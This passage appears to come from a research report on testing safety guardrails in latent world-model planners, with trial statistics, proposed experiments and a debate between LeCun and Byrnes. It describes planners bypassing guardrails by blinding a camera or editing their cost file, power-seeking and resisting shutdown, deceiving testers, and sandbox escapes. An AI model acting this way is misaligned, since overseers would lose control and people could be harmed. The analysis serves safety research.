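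Current latent planners can't apply written rules the way SafePred can. SafePred's world model can process a written rule against publishing personal data and detect such data in a report. V-JEPA 2-AC's latent states come from camera images and its actions are gripper movements, so it can't represent who may see a file. DreamGuard predicts latent states for digital work, but it uses them to check a language model's proposals rather than to plan.

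The text experiments also involved little search, so their guardrails had few candidate actions to judge at each step. Chen's team had its agent propose one action at a time, and Zhao's agents submitted a new proposal only after the gate blocked the last one. In the power-strip case, repeating a proposal was enough to get a dangerous action approved. V-JEPA 2-AC scores 8,000 candidates for each action it executes, so it would have far more chances to find one that a guardrail misjudges.

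## Which guardrail claims could be tested now, and how?

Released models and simulators are good enough to test the first four statements of the guardrail claim: that the agent optimises only the cost it is given, that the guardrail cost detects violations, that the world model predicts them, and that this remains true with more search and longer horizons. Published experiments cover parts of these tests, but none appears to have varied the guardrail's weight or the amount of search while counting violations.

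### Models, code and benchmarks

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is an open platform that combines several planners from earlier sections with common search methods and simulators. Every search method on it calls the same function, `get_cost`, which returns a number for each candidate plan. Experimenters could add a weighted guardrail cost to that number. For a hard constraint, the function could return a prohibitively high number for any plan that breaks the rule.

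With CEM, the experimenters would have to explicitly discard plans that break the hard constraint. In the released LeWM and DINO-WM settings, CEM keeps the 30 best-scoring of 300 plans and uses them to generate the next round of samples. If only 10 plans obey the rule, at least 20 that break it would still influence that round.

Terver and colleagues released code, data and checkpoints for their JEPA-WMs, in a framework that also covers DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. They ran V-JEPA 2-AC in the RoboCasa simulator, so a first guardrail test of that model doesn't need a real robot arm. But its success rates there were low, and a planner that rarely makes progress has few chances to break a rule.

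VParkBench, the parking benchmark that Kim and colleagues built for JEPA-Shield, is the closest thing to a violation benchmark for latent planners. It has 96 scenarios in each of three settings and sorts every trial into success, unsafe or safe failure. The team is waiting for a legal review before releasing it. Its scenarios are also too hard for planners that use goal images. DINO-WM and LeWM failed to park the vehicle in any of the car or trailer scenarios.

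*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports violation rates for each rule, but for policies that map images and instructions directly to actions. OpenVLA-7B, one such open policy, broke some individual rules in 10 to 13 per cent of episodes. These rates can't be added because a policy can break several rules in one episode. The benchmark measures overall safety by counting episodes without any violation, which is also the right measure for a planner with several guardrails.

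| Resource | Planners | What a guardrail test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| stable-worldmodel | LeWM, DINO-WM, PLDM, TD-MPC2 | A guardrail cost and a violation count |
| JEPA-WM release | JEPA-WM, DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC | A guardrail cost and a violation count |
| SLS² code | SLS² and versions without its error margin | A range of weights and search sizes |
| VParkBench | JEPA-Shield, LeWM, DINO-WM | Public release |
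| SafeVLA-Bench | None, only policies | Latent planners |

### Who decides whether the planner broke the rule?

Experimenters must count violations without relying on the planner's model. If the encoder doesn't represent a hand, a violation detector that uses the same encoder will miss it too. In a simulator, experimenters can read positions and contacts directly. On a real arm, they could use a force sensor and a tracking system with its own cameras.

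Executing a plan does not by itself make the measurement independent of the planner. Tian and colleagues ran their plans in a simulator, but their "true cost" is the planner's own latent distance, computed on the image the plan actually led to. That suits their question about prediction errors. A guardrail test would have to use the simulator to check whether the cube hit something, as their study did to check whether a plan had reached its goal.

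The check also has to run at every simulator step. Kim and colleagues prove their safety guarantee only for the end of each 0.2-second action block. A vehicle at the top speed of 1.5 metres per second moves 30 cm in that time, far enough to clip the corner of a parked car between two checks.

### How many trials are enough?

If a planner breaks a rule with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

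p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column below shows how long V-JEPA 2-AC would spend planning if every trial were a pick-and-place task, with 18 steps and 16 seconds of planning per step.

| Trials, all without violation | Violation rate still possible | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 48 minutes |
| 35 | 8.2% | 2.8 hours |
| 299 | just under 1% | 24 hours |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 10 days |

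These bounds are one-sided. The two-sided intervals in earlier sections reach slightly higher, at 10 per cent instead of 8.2 for 35 clean trials. The times leave out moving the arm and resetting the table. Smaller models are much faster. At SLS²'s 0.36 seconds per step, planning would take about 3 hours for 299 trials of 100 steps each, and about 30 hours for 2,995.

If one violation occurs, the experimenters need 473 trials instead of 299 to show that the violation rate is below 1 per cent. They should plan for this, because even a fairly safe planner will often commit at least one violation. A planner with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without one.

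Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how many tasks the robot does. A robot that breaks a rule in 1 per cent of tasks and does 100 independent tasks a day has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation each day. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is still almost 10 per cent.

The formula assumes independent trials, so each of the 299 trials should use a different arrangement, rather than repeating a few as the robot tests in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* did. The bound also applies only to the trained model tested, so experimenters would have to run the trials again for each newly trained version.

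A large guardrail effect takes fewer trials to detect than a small one. If a guardrail cuts the violation rate from 50 to 10 per cent, roughly 20 trials with it and 20 without give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The same chance of detecting a cut from 10 to 5 per cent requires about 435 of each. Most of the following tests could therefore begin with a few dozen trials, and only a guardrail that does well in those would need hundreds.

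### A shortcut through a forbidden zone

A good test of the first three statements is a task whose fastest solution breaks the rule. OGBench Cube, in which a simulated arm moves a cube to a target, would work well. On the stable-worldmodel platform, LeWM succeeds in 72 per cent of Cube trials and DINO-WM in 86 per cent.

The experimenters would forbid the cube to enter a column of space halfway along the straight line to its target, leaving room to go around. A small network would read the cube's position from each predicted latent state, which is known to work almost perfectly for LeWM. The guardrail cost for each state could be

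G = max(0, r − d)²

where r is the radius of the column and d is the predicted horizontal distance between the cube and the column's centre. The planner would add up G over the whole predicted path.

The column should be defined only by coordinates, not drawn in the image, because these models are sensitive to small visual changes. When Maes and colleagues changed the background colour in Push-T, LeWM's success rate fell from 51 to 6 per cent. A painted warning zone might stop the planner from working at all, and the guardrail would wrongly appear to have kept it out of the zone.

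The planner would attempt the same start and goal pairs without a guardrail, with weights from very low to very high, and with a hard constraint. If no plan satisfies the constraint, the arm would stop and hold the cube still. For each executed movement, they would compare the model's prediction with the simulator's record:

| Model predicted | Simulator recorded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
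| Violation | Violation | The planner accepted the penalty |
| No violation | Violation | The guardrail cost or the world model was wrong |
| Violation | No violation | The guardrail was too cautious |

Violations of the first kind should disappear as the weight rises, and a hard constraint should exclude them from the start. If they persist under the hard constraint, the agent isn't acting as its cost function specifies, which would count against the first statement. A log of plan costs would provide a second check, as long as the experimenters account for CEM returning an average of its best plans.

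Violations of the second kind remain however high the weight is. To find their cause, the experimenters could encode the image recorded during the violation and compute the guardrail cost again. If the cost is still zero, the guardrail doesn't detect the violation, and the second statement fails. If the cost is now positive, the guardrail detects the violation but the world model didn't predict it, and the third statement fails. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues for this kind of separation, because otherwise a failure caused by a missing safety objective may be attributed to an accurate model, or an inaccurate model may go unnoticed because the objective is complete.

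A reference run would show how much of the task is possible within the rule. Mootz and colleagues built a reference filter that reads a block's true position from the simulator. With it, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter, so the rule itself didn't prevent success. In the cube test, a planner that uses the simulator as its world model could provide this reference.

Parts of this test have already been run. The bouncing-ball experiment used a penalty of this form but reported results for only one penalty setting, and Kim and colleagues used the same weight for all their safety penalties. Nath and colleagues compared a hard constraint with no constraint, and their Cube results are already evidence against a hard constraint that makes no allowance for prediction error. In Younger's trials of a constrained planner, between a fifth and a quarter of episodes still ended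 in a violation. Most of these violations came after the model had flagged the plan as unsafe, and the planner had no fallback. A rule for what to do when there is no safe plan might have prevented those violations, whereas better predictions would not have.

A planner could pass this test and still cause other damage on its way around the column. The best filter that Mootz and colleagues tested prevented most contacts with the block, but its episodes ended in contact with a wall more often than the other filters' episodes did. The experimenters should therefore record every collision, including those that no rule forbids.

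### The same guardrail with more search

The first half of the fourth statement is that a guardrail still works when the planner searches harder. Experimenters could test this on the cube task too. They would fix the model, the guardrail and its weight, and run CEM for 60 iterations. They would execute the plan from every iteration, always from the same starting state. This follows Tian and colleagues, who found that more search can make plans worse at reaching the goal. They would then repeat the test with 100, 300 and 900 samples per iteration.

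For 200 start and goal pairs and one sample size, the test requires executing 12,000 plans. Each plan has 25 actions in the released LeWM settings, so the total is 300,000 simulator steps. A small laboratory could run that many in simulation, but the test would be impractical on a real robot.

The result would be two curves, one for the share of plans that the model predicts will break the rule and one for the share that break it when executed. If the guardrail works, both fall towards zero. If predicted violations disappear while executed ones level off at, say, 10 per cent, the model is failing to predict some violations, but more search isn't making the problem worse. That result would count against the third statement. If executed violations rise while predicted ones fall, the search is finding harmful plans that the model predicts are safe, and the fourth statement fails.

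The experimenters need the same curves without the guardrail to measure how many violations it prevents at each amount of search. More search also makes a planner better at finding the shortcut, so violations may rise without the guardrail simply because the planner solves the task more efficiently.

A moderate sample is enough because each start and goal pair is compared with itself. Suppose 20 of the 200 pairs are safe after 10 iterations but not after 30, and the reverse is true of 5. If extra search made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

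A finer measure is how much of a difference in predicted cost carries over to the true cost. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and found that 85 per cent of the difference carried over at iteration 10, but only 44 per cent at iteration 20. The same calculation for the guardrail cost could show its reliability declining before violations become common.

No published test seems to cover this design. The experimenters should run the test once with replanning and once without.

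A guardrail that holds up under CEM with 900 samples per iteration and 60 iterations has been tested against 54,000 candidate plans. It might still fail under a larger search or a different search method. The stable-worldmodel platform makes it easy to test a different method, because its gradient methods use the same get_cost function as CEM. They follow the slope of the cost, so they may find errors that random sampling misses.

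### Rules and scenes that calibration did not cover

LeCun's main argument for guardrails is that they should hold in situations the agent wasn't trained for, so the second and third statements should be tested with a new rule or a new scene. The natural guardrail to test is one with a measured error margin, such as SLS² or JEPA-Shield, because versions without the margin already fail in familiar scenes.

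The experimenters would calibrate the error margin on the cube task with its usual appearance, freeze every component, and then change one feature of the task at a time. The stable-worldmodel platform can alter colours, lighting, sizes and shapes, as well as physical properties that a camera can't see, such as mass and friction. A heavier cube is a particularly good test because the image looks normal but the arm may respond differently.

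The first thing to measure is whether the error margin still holds in the changed scene. Kim and colleagues calibrated the margin on 1,000 trajectories to contain the true path 95 per cent of the time. If it still holds, about 95 of 100 new trajectories should stay inside it. If 88 or fewer do, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, the margin no longer applies.

The experimenters would then measure the violation rate. They can't use the average prediction error instead. In Push-T, Maes and colleagues found that prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped at all four levels of unfamiliarity they tested.

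Low violation rates can be misleading in this test. If a new background colour disrupts the planner so much that the arm barely moves, the arm will break few rules. Suppose that the arm comes near the forbidden column in only 10 of 100 trials and never enters it. Only those 10 trials are useful evidence, and they are consistent with a violation rate of up to 26 per cent when the arm comes near. The experimenters should report how often the arm came near the column as well as how often it entered.

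How to test a guardrail on a new rule depends on the guardrail. If the rule is geometric, experimenters can move the column somewhere no calibration trajectory came near, without retraining anything. SLS²'s classifier learned one specific rule, so a new rule requires new labelled images. AnySafe, which takes an image of the forbidden outcome as input, comes closest to a published test of new rules, but it filtered recorded actions and a policy's actions, not a planner's.

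Including one rule that is expected to fail would help catch mistakes in the experiment. LeWM's latent states contain no usable information about the cube's rotation, so a guardrail against turning the cube more than 45 degrees shouldn't work with that model. If it appears to work, the experimenters have probably made a mistake, such as choosing tasks in which the cube never needs to turn.

The guardrail fails this test if its margin stops holding or its violation rate rises in scenes where the planner can still do the task. If the planner can't do the task either, the result is weak evidence about the guardrail. Published evidence suggests failures are likely, since the Skittles filter didn't prevent spills from stiffer M&M bags. VParkBench covers new parking arrangements but not new surroundings.

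Passing such a test would show only that the guardrail works for the changes the testers thought to make. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that simulating the costs of known constraints can't identify real hazards that the designers left out. For example, testing a guardrail with cubes of 50 colours doesn't show whether it would work when a child reaches for one.

### Longer plans with self-chosen sub-goals

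The rest of the fourth statement concerns longer horizons. Laboratories could use Push-T to test a planner that sets its own sub-goals, with a forbidden zone on the table between the block and its target. HWM, a planner of this kind built on DINO-WM, still solves most Push-T tasks when the goal is 75 time steps away. Laboratories could also build such a planner from a released LeWM by freezing the pretrained model and adding a high-level predictor, as in *Mind the Gap*.

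The experimenters would place the goal 25, 50 and 75 time steps away and compare four versions of the planner:

- no guardrail
- a guardrail only on the low-level plan
- a guardrail on both levels
- a guardrail on the low-level plan, with safe sub-goals supplied by the simulator

The last version shows what the planner could achieve if its sub-goals were always safe. If that version does well and the other guarded versions don't, the problem is the sub-goals the planner chooses for itself. The experimenters should also count how often the planner gets stuck at the edge of the zone.

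Longer tasks give a planner more time to break a rule, so the analysis has to allow for task length. If the violation rate is 1 per cent over 25 steps and the risk per step stays constant, the rate should be about 3 per cent over 75 steps. A rate well above 3 per cent would count against the fourth statement, because it would mean the guardrail becomes less reliable as plans get longer.

The simulator shows what the block does, but it can't be used to check a sub-goal directly, because a sub-goal is a latent state that may not correspond to any real scene. The experimenters could find the recorded image whose latent state is most similar to the sub-goal and check whether the block is inside the zone in that image. This relies on the model's own representations to measure similarity, so it can help explain a violation but can't replace the count of violations. They should also look for violations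 in which the high-level states before and after are both outside the zone, which suggests that the high-level plan jumped over it.

*Mind the Gap* reports a further risk at the high level, where an unrestricted search can select long movements that score well under the model but give the low-level planner poor targets. Keeping the search close to movements from the training recordings raised success on the longest Push-T tasks by 14.7 per cent over the single-level planner. The guardrail test should include versions with and without this restriction. The restriction may reduce violations by keeping sub-goals realistic, but it may also steer the planner into the zone if the recordings often pass through it.

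There is little published evidence on horizons and safety. Younger tested longer horizons with a safety constraint but changed the world model along with the horizon, so the results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Neither HWM nor Zhang and colleagues' H-JEPA planner had a guardrail cost. Some planners also struggle to reach distant goals, even before safety is considered. In tests by Kim and colleagues, LeWM reached at least 97 per cent of its parking goals when the goal images were about 1 metre away, but at most 21 per cent when they were 4 metres away. The team used different recordings for each distance, so distance may not be the only cause of the drop.

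Even a clean result would apply only to two-level planning with one block on a table. LeCun's example of hierarchical planning starts with the goal "get to Paris", and no released planner works at that level of abstraction.

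## Which guardrail claims cannot yet be tested?

Two versions of the guardrail claim cannot yet be tested. One is that the agent cannot change or bypass its costs, and the other is that a finite set of guardrails covers the harms that matter. Both are about an agent that understands people, pursues goals for days and may be able to access the computer it runs on. No latent planner can do these things yet, so the debate relies on arguments, analogies and evidence from much simpler systems.

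### Why fixed cost code proves little today

V-JEPA 2-AC can't alter its own cost function, because its actions are seven numbers that move a gripper, and no combination of them can edit a file. It would never break a rule against doing so, even if the cost code had no protection. Zero violations in 299 trials puts the violation rate below 1 per cent only if the agent could have broken the rule in each trial.

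A real test needs an action that weakens the guardrail, a world model that predicts the effect of that action, and a task that has a lower cost afterwards. Suppose a robot has to cross a workshop five times while a ceiling camera detects people. Each detour around people adds 4 to the task cost, so the safe plan costs 20. The robot could instead turn the camera to the wall, at a cost of 1, and take the direct route. If the model correctly predicts that the camera will show only a wall, a guardrail that detects people in the latent state returns 0, and the plan costs 1. The robot has then bypassed the guardrail without any change to the cost code or error in the prediction.

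Laboratories could try a small version of this test in a simulator today by giving a robot arm a screen it can move to block the camera's view. The training recordings would have to include blocked views, or the model couldn't predict them. The test would show whether the search finds this bypass, but it couldn't rule out others.

If the agent can edit its own code, the result depends on which version of the cost module scores the states after the edit. If the edited module scores them and now returns 0 for everything, the edit looks like an excellent plan. If the original module scores the whole plan, it should count any later violations against the edit, but only if the world model predicts those violations and the plan extends far enough to include them.

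Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, describes a related risk in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026). In many systems, a learned critic scores plans based on the costs the agent has experienced so far. If a guardrail has never been triggered, the critic has learned nothing from it, so the agent could delete it without predicting any loss. LeCun's design partly protects against this because the intrinsic cost can score predicted states directly, including kinds the agent has never encountered. However, only the critic can estimate costs beyond the planning horizon.

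### What current planners lack

| What a test needs | Why it matters | What current planners have |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that affect the cost module or its sensors | Without them, tampering is impossible | Movements of an arm, a vehicle or a simulated body |
| A model of people | Rules about obedience and empathy depend on what people want and know | Short-range forecasts of visible actions |
| Goals pursued over days | Gaining resources or trust pays off late | Plans that mostly cover seconds |
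| A configurator | It can change the weight of each cost from task to task | Weights that people or a fixed formula set |
| A critic trained on the intrinsic cost | It judges what happens beyond the planning horizon | Values learned from reward or for a single kind of failure |

At V-JEPA 2-AC's four steps per second, one day is 345,600 steps. H-JEPA doubles the length of a step at each level. Starting from a quarter of a second, it would need 19 levels above the first for one step to cover a day, but its developers tested at most four levels in total.

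The configurator could undermine a guardrail even if the designers fixed the guardrail's weight. Take the knife example again, and let the configurator set a weight u on the task cost:

J = u × T + 10 × G

Plan A hits the hand (T = 0, G = 1) and plan B stops short of it (T = 5, G = 0). With u = 1, A scores 10 and B scores 5, so the planner picks B. With u = 3, A still scores 10 but B scores 15, so the planner picks A and the knife hits the hand. Raising the task weight has the same effect as lowering the guardrail weight. A hard constraint would prevent this, but the configurator also adjusts the perception module for each task. If it tuned perception to find tools, the latent state might no longer include a bystander.

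Experimenters could build a simple configurator in simulation, train it to complete tasks that the guardrail makes harder, and count violations as training continues. The other gaps will take longer to close. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), AMI Labs is aiming at industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care, and LeCun doesn't expect "a country of geniuses in a data center" next year. Experimenters could use a process controller to test a limit on pressure or temperature, but not a guardrail for empathy.

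### How a fixed cost could lead to power-seeking

Byrnes made a detailed case against LeCun's cost module in a 2023 post, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He begins with three drives that LeCun's 2022 paper suggests for the intrinsic cost: hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity.

Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 100 if its battery runs out, and its model predicts a 5 per cent chance that people will forget to charge it. Relying on people then has an expected penalty of 5. If getting its own charger carries a penalty of 1, the planner gets the charger. Similar reasoning favours talking people into charging it and preventing them from switching it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals benefit from the same means, such as resources, survival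 and freedom from interference. The agent doesn't need a drive for power to pursue them. Deception can arise in the same way. If the model predicts that people would stop a plan they knew about, hiding the plan lowers its expected penalty.

Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes replies that the agent may need curiosity to learn, and that even a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

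Curiosity also conflicts with a promising safety method. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that an agent unsure of an action's outcome should take the action and observe the result. The UNISafe filter instead treats uncertain predictions as failures. Designers who wanted both curiosity and the filter would need a further rule about which experiments are safe.

Some other part of the cost therefore has to outweigh these incentives. In his paper, LeCun suggests social drives, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in people nearby, but doesn't explain how to compute them. Byrnes guesses that people would rate frames of the robot's video on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?", a network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would freeze that network inside the cost module.

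He expects such a cost to fail even if the network predicts the ratings well. An agent could strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, and they might get top ratings for joy while constantly praising it. The network will also encounter scenes unlike any that people rated, and the planner will favour those the network scores too highly. In one of his examples, the agent makes films of happy people and discovers that certain odd textures produce extreme scores. The critic has the same weakness when it judges plans unlike any it has encountered.

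Existing planners provide some evidence for this mechanism. In experiments by Tian's team, search found plans that a learned model scored far too highly. The frozen classifier in SLS² performed well in simulation, but its planner had to stay near recorded states. Byrnes objects that this kind of restriction also rules out original ideas, so developers who want such ideas would eventually loosen it. His claim about developers is a prediction, not an experimental result, but a system meant to do research does face a trade-off between staying near recorded states and producing original ideas.

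Byrnes thinks every cost function proposed to him so far would fail, and most of the proposals fall into three groups:

- *Measures with terrible optimal solutions.* An agent rewarded whenever its supervisor presses "approve" could kidnap the supervisor's children to keep the approvals coming.
- *Ideas too vague to program.* "Flourishing" and "cooperation" are examples.
- *Trained models.* A strong search finds inputs that they score wrongly.

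He thinks a solution probably exists, because people often care about each other, and he doesn't claim to have proved that no cost function can work. He calls the approach "terrifying" but not "guaranteed-fatal".

Hard constraints weaken his argument somewhat. A rule against leaving the room would stop the agent from fetching its own charger. The planner would then choose the next best plan, which might be to persuade its owner to buy a second charger. Nobody knows whether designers could list enough rules to exclude every harmful alternative.

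### Instincts, aeroplanes and simple rules

LeCun's main reply is that nature has already solved a similar problem. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes him as calling guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". Evolution gave parents a drive to care for their young, and The Decoder reports him saying that this drive also leads people to protect cute animals they might otherwise eat.

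The analogy supports the claim, which Byrnes accepts, that built-in drives can lead an intelligent agent to care about others. But it doesn't provide the cost function. Byrnes guesses that the human version would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and says nobody knows what they are. The example of cute animals is also a problem for LeCun, because it suggests that the drive responds to signs such as helplessness wherever they appear. A guardrail based on such signs could protect the wrong things and miss people who need protection.

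LeCun's second reply is that engineers make dangerous machines safe by improving them step by step. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to aeroplane safety, which depends on careful engineering and regulation. His best evidence is automatic emergency braking, which uses neural networks to recognise obstacles. He told Manyika that frontal collisions fell by 40 per cent after it became mandatory in Europe. This shows that a rule like "Don't run people over" can prevent real accidents even when a trained network detects the danger. However, emergency braking is a safety filter for human drivers, not a guardrail cost in a planner, and most of the collisions still happened.

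An agent, unlike an aeroplane, could also take its inspectors into account when it plans. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent would predict that people might shut it down for bad behaviour, and so would hide it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that earlier, weaker agents would misbehave openly, but doubts that engineers could do more than patch each problem they found.

His evidence comes from cases where search found solutions that programmers hadn't intended. In one, a student evolved a program to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board, and it won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Such cases are well documented, but the programs were confined to simple environments where programmers could fix each exploit. The claim that a more capable agent would deceive its testers is an extrapolation, and researchers can't test it with current latent planners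 because those planners have no model of their testers.

LeCun's third reply, that designers can add many simple rules, is the easiest to check because designers can test each rule separately. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post suggests a reasonable way to add such rules to an "immutable" cost module, in which the agent can never change the module but engineers revise it slowly and cautiously between versions. A capable agent might then try to influence the engineers instead.

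### Can a planner measure submission and empathy?

LeCun uses a workplace analogy to argue for AI's submission to humans. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes him as observing that political, business and military leaders often direct people smarter than themselves. LeCun told Manyika that with AI research assistants, too, "we will still be their boss". Hinton disagrees, arguing that keeping machines permanently subservient won't work. The analogy leaves out much of what keeps employees cooperative, including wages, laws and their own conscience, whereas a planner has only its cost functions.

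A guardrail cost must also be a number that the planner can compute. The table lists possible measures and how a plan could score well on each without satisfying the intended rule.

| Guardrail | Possible measure | How a plan could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Seconds of movement after a stop signal | Keep people away from the stop button |
| Submission | Share of instructions carried out | Steer people towards easy instructions, or obey a burglar |
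| Submission | Approvals from a supervisor | Deceive or threaten the supervisor |
| Empathy | Signs of joy in faces and voices | Drug people |
| Empathy | Number of injuries | Lock people in a padded room |
| Empathy | Predicted judgement of informed people | Find outcomes that the prediction gets wrong |

The stop signal is the most practical measure of submission. Engineers could test it on a robot arm now, treating any movement after the signal, beyond what braking requires, as a violation of a hard constraint. To keep the agent from hiding the stop button, they could have the planner predict at every step whether the arm would stop if someone tried to press the button. That would cover physical obstruction but not deception, because an agent could leave the button working and mislead people into thinking they had no reason to press it.

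For empathy, injuries are the easiest thing to measure, but counting them mostly repeats the rule against hurting people. Another comment on Byrnes's post suggests the more ambitious standard of how people today would judge the outcome if they knew all about it and nobody had manipulated them. This would rule out the heroin example, because most people would reject that future in advance, whatever they said once drugged. The measure would need a model of human judgement, and a strong search could exploit that model's errors. Its designers would also have to decide whose judgement counts when people disagree.

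Text-based guardrails such as SafePred could test a crude version of this standard, but latent planners have no way to represent people's objections.

### Leaky sandboxes

In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. He blamed poor human oversight and system design, said many AI labs don't understand the basics of cybersecurity, and called the incidents "totally preventable".

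LeCun's view that the agents did what people had asked is close to Byrnes's warning that computers follow their code and not the programmer's intentions. LeCun points to better containment as the remedy. Byrnes accepts that containment works for simple agents, but expects it to fail once agents can plan creatively in the real world.

If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, his own proposal has a problem, because he wants designers to find the right guardrails by testing systems in sandboxes. Testing most needs a secure sandbox when an agent's guardrails still have errors. The cost module would also depend on computer security, because if an agent can write code, the module is "immutable" only as long as the agent can't get past the protections around its file.

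A guardrail might have stopped the attack by forbidding connections to any computer not on an approved list. Network logs would make violations easy to count. But a sandbox already enforces such a list, and designers who overlook a route out of the sandbox may overlook it in the guardrail too. A rule against using computers without their owners' permission would also cover routes nobody thought of, though the world model would have to represent permission.

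The incidents are weak evidence about LeCun's design because they involved language-model agents. A direct test would put a planner on an isolated computer with an unprotected copy of its cost file and give it a task that becomes easier if it edits the file. The experimenters would count how often it edits the file. The test requires a latent planner that acts on a computer, and even DreamGuard, the closest system so far, doesn't plan.
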